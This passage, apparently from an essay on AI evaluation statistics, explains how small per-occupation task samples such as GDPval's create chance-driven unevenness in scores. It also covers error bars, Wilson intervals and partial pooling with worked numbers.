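A model that would pass about 50% of tasks in every one of 44 occupations has a flat true profile. If a test has five pass-or-fail tasks per occupation, as many as GDPval's public set, the model's observed success rates will have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Around eight occupations will show rates of 20% or less, and another eight will show 80% or more. A reader could easily mistake these chance differences for real ones and try to explain why the model is bad at accounting but good at nursing. With 30 tasks per occupation, as in the full GDPval set, the standard deviation falls to about 9 points, and the rates will range from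 roughly 30% to 70%.

Grading each task repeatedly helps somewhat. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score on *n* tasks into two parts,

(*V* + *R*/*K*)/*n*.

*V* is the variance between tasks, which comes from the tester's choice of tasks. *R* is the random variation when a model repeats the same task, and *K* is the number of attempts at each task. More attempts reduce the contribution of *R* but not that of *V*.

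Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each model and task. If a model's chances on different tasks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, nine independent comparisons per task would lower the standard deviation for five tasks from 22 points to 14, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 13.

Repeated attempts may improve the precision of real results even less. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With that pattern, nine attempts would lower the standard deviation only from 22 points to 20. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI for language teaching with three answers per task, differences between tasks accounted for 85% to 92% of the variance in a model's overall score. When task differences account for that much of the variance, money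 is better spent on new tasks than on more grading.

The usual error bars can hide how imprecise a small sample is. If a model passes all five tasks in an occupation, the standard formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. For a model that passes all five tasks, the Wilson interval is 57% to 100%.

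A statistical test can check whether a profile is more uneven than chance would explain. *L2-Bench* applied two such tests to the scores of nine models in 12 areas of teaching skill, and both rejected a flat profile for every model. These tests alone don't establish its conclusion that each model has its own genuine profile, because harder tasks in one area would make every model look uneven in the same way. To find unevenness specific to one model, the analyst has to check whether its strong and weak areas differ from those of other models.

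### Partial pooling

One way to handle groups with few tasks is *partial pooling*, which combines each group's results with those of the other groups. It moves each group's success rate towards the average, and moves it further when the evidence for that group is weaker. This is a compromise between two extremes. Complete pooling gives all 44 occupations the same success rate, which erases every real difference between them. Estimating each occupation from its own five tasks alone produces the false peaks and troughs.

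In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

*m* + *B*(*x* − *m*), with *B* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *v*).

Here *x* is the group's own rate, *m* is the average of all groups, *τ* is the standard deviation of the true rates, and *v* is the variance due to chance.

Suppose the 44 observed rates average 50% and have a standard deviation of 25 points. Their variance is 625, and with five tasks per occupation, chance explains 500 of it. The remaining 125 implies that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and *B* is 125/625, or 0.2. If the model passed four of five tasks in an occupation, the estimate for that occupation is therefore 56% instead of 80%. If the model had passed 24 of 30, chance would explain much less of the variance, *B* would be 0.6, and the estimate would be 68%.

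A *hierarchical model* estimates the group rates and their true spread together. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version in which the number of correct answers in each group follows a binomial distribution, and the groups' true success rates come from a shared beta distribution, a curve that can be bell-like or skewed. The model reduces the random variation that groups with few questions add to the results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also uses partial pooling to save money, by ending a test once the estimate for a group is precise enough. The biology trial's combined analysis used partial pooling too. Hong and colleagues tried the analysis with and without pooling across the five laboratory tasks, and chose the pooled version because it better predicted results left out of the calculation.

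Partial pooling can't make up for having only five tasks per occupation. With only 44 occupations, the observed variance of 625 has a standard error of roughly 130, so the data can't rule out that the true rates are all the same. Pooling also hides some real jaggedness while reducing the false kind. If the true success rate in one occupation is 95% and the model passes all five tasks, the pooled estimate is still only 60%.

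It also assumes that, before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect one group to differ from the rest. That would be a bad assumption for the firm's very hard tasks, since pulling their 10% towards the overall 85% would make the estimate much worse. In such cases she can pool only similar groups, or pull each group's estimate towards a rate predicted from features such as task length.
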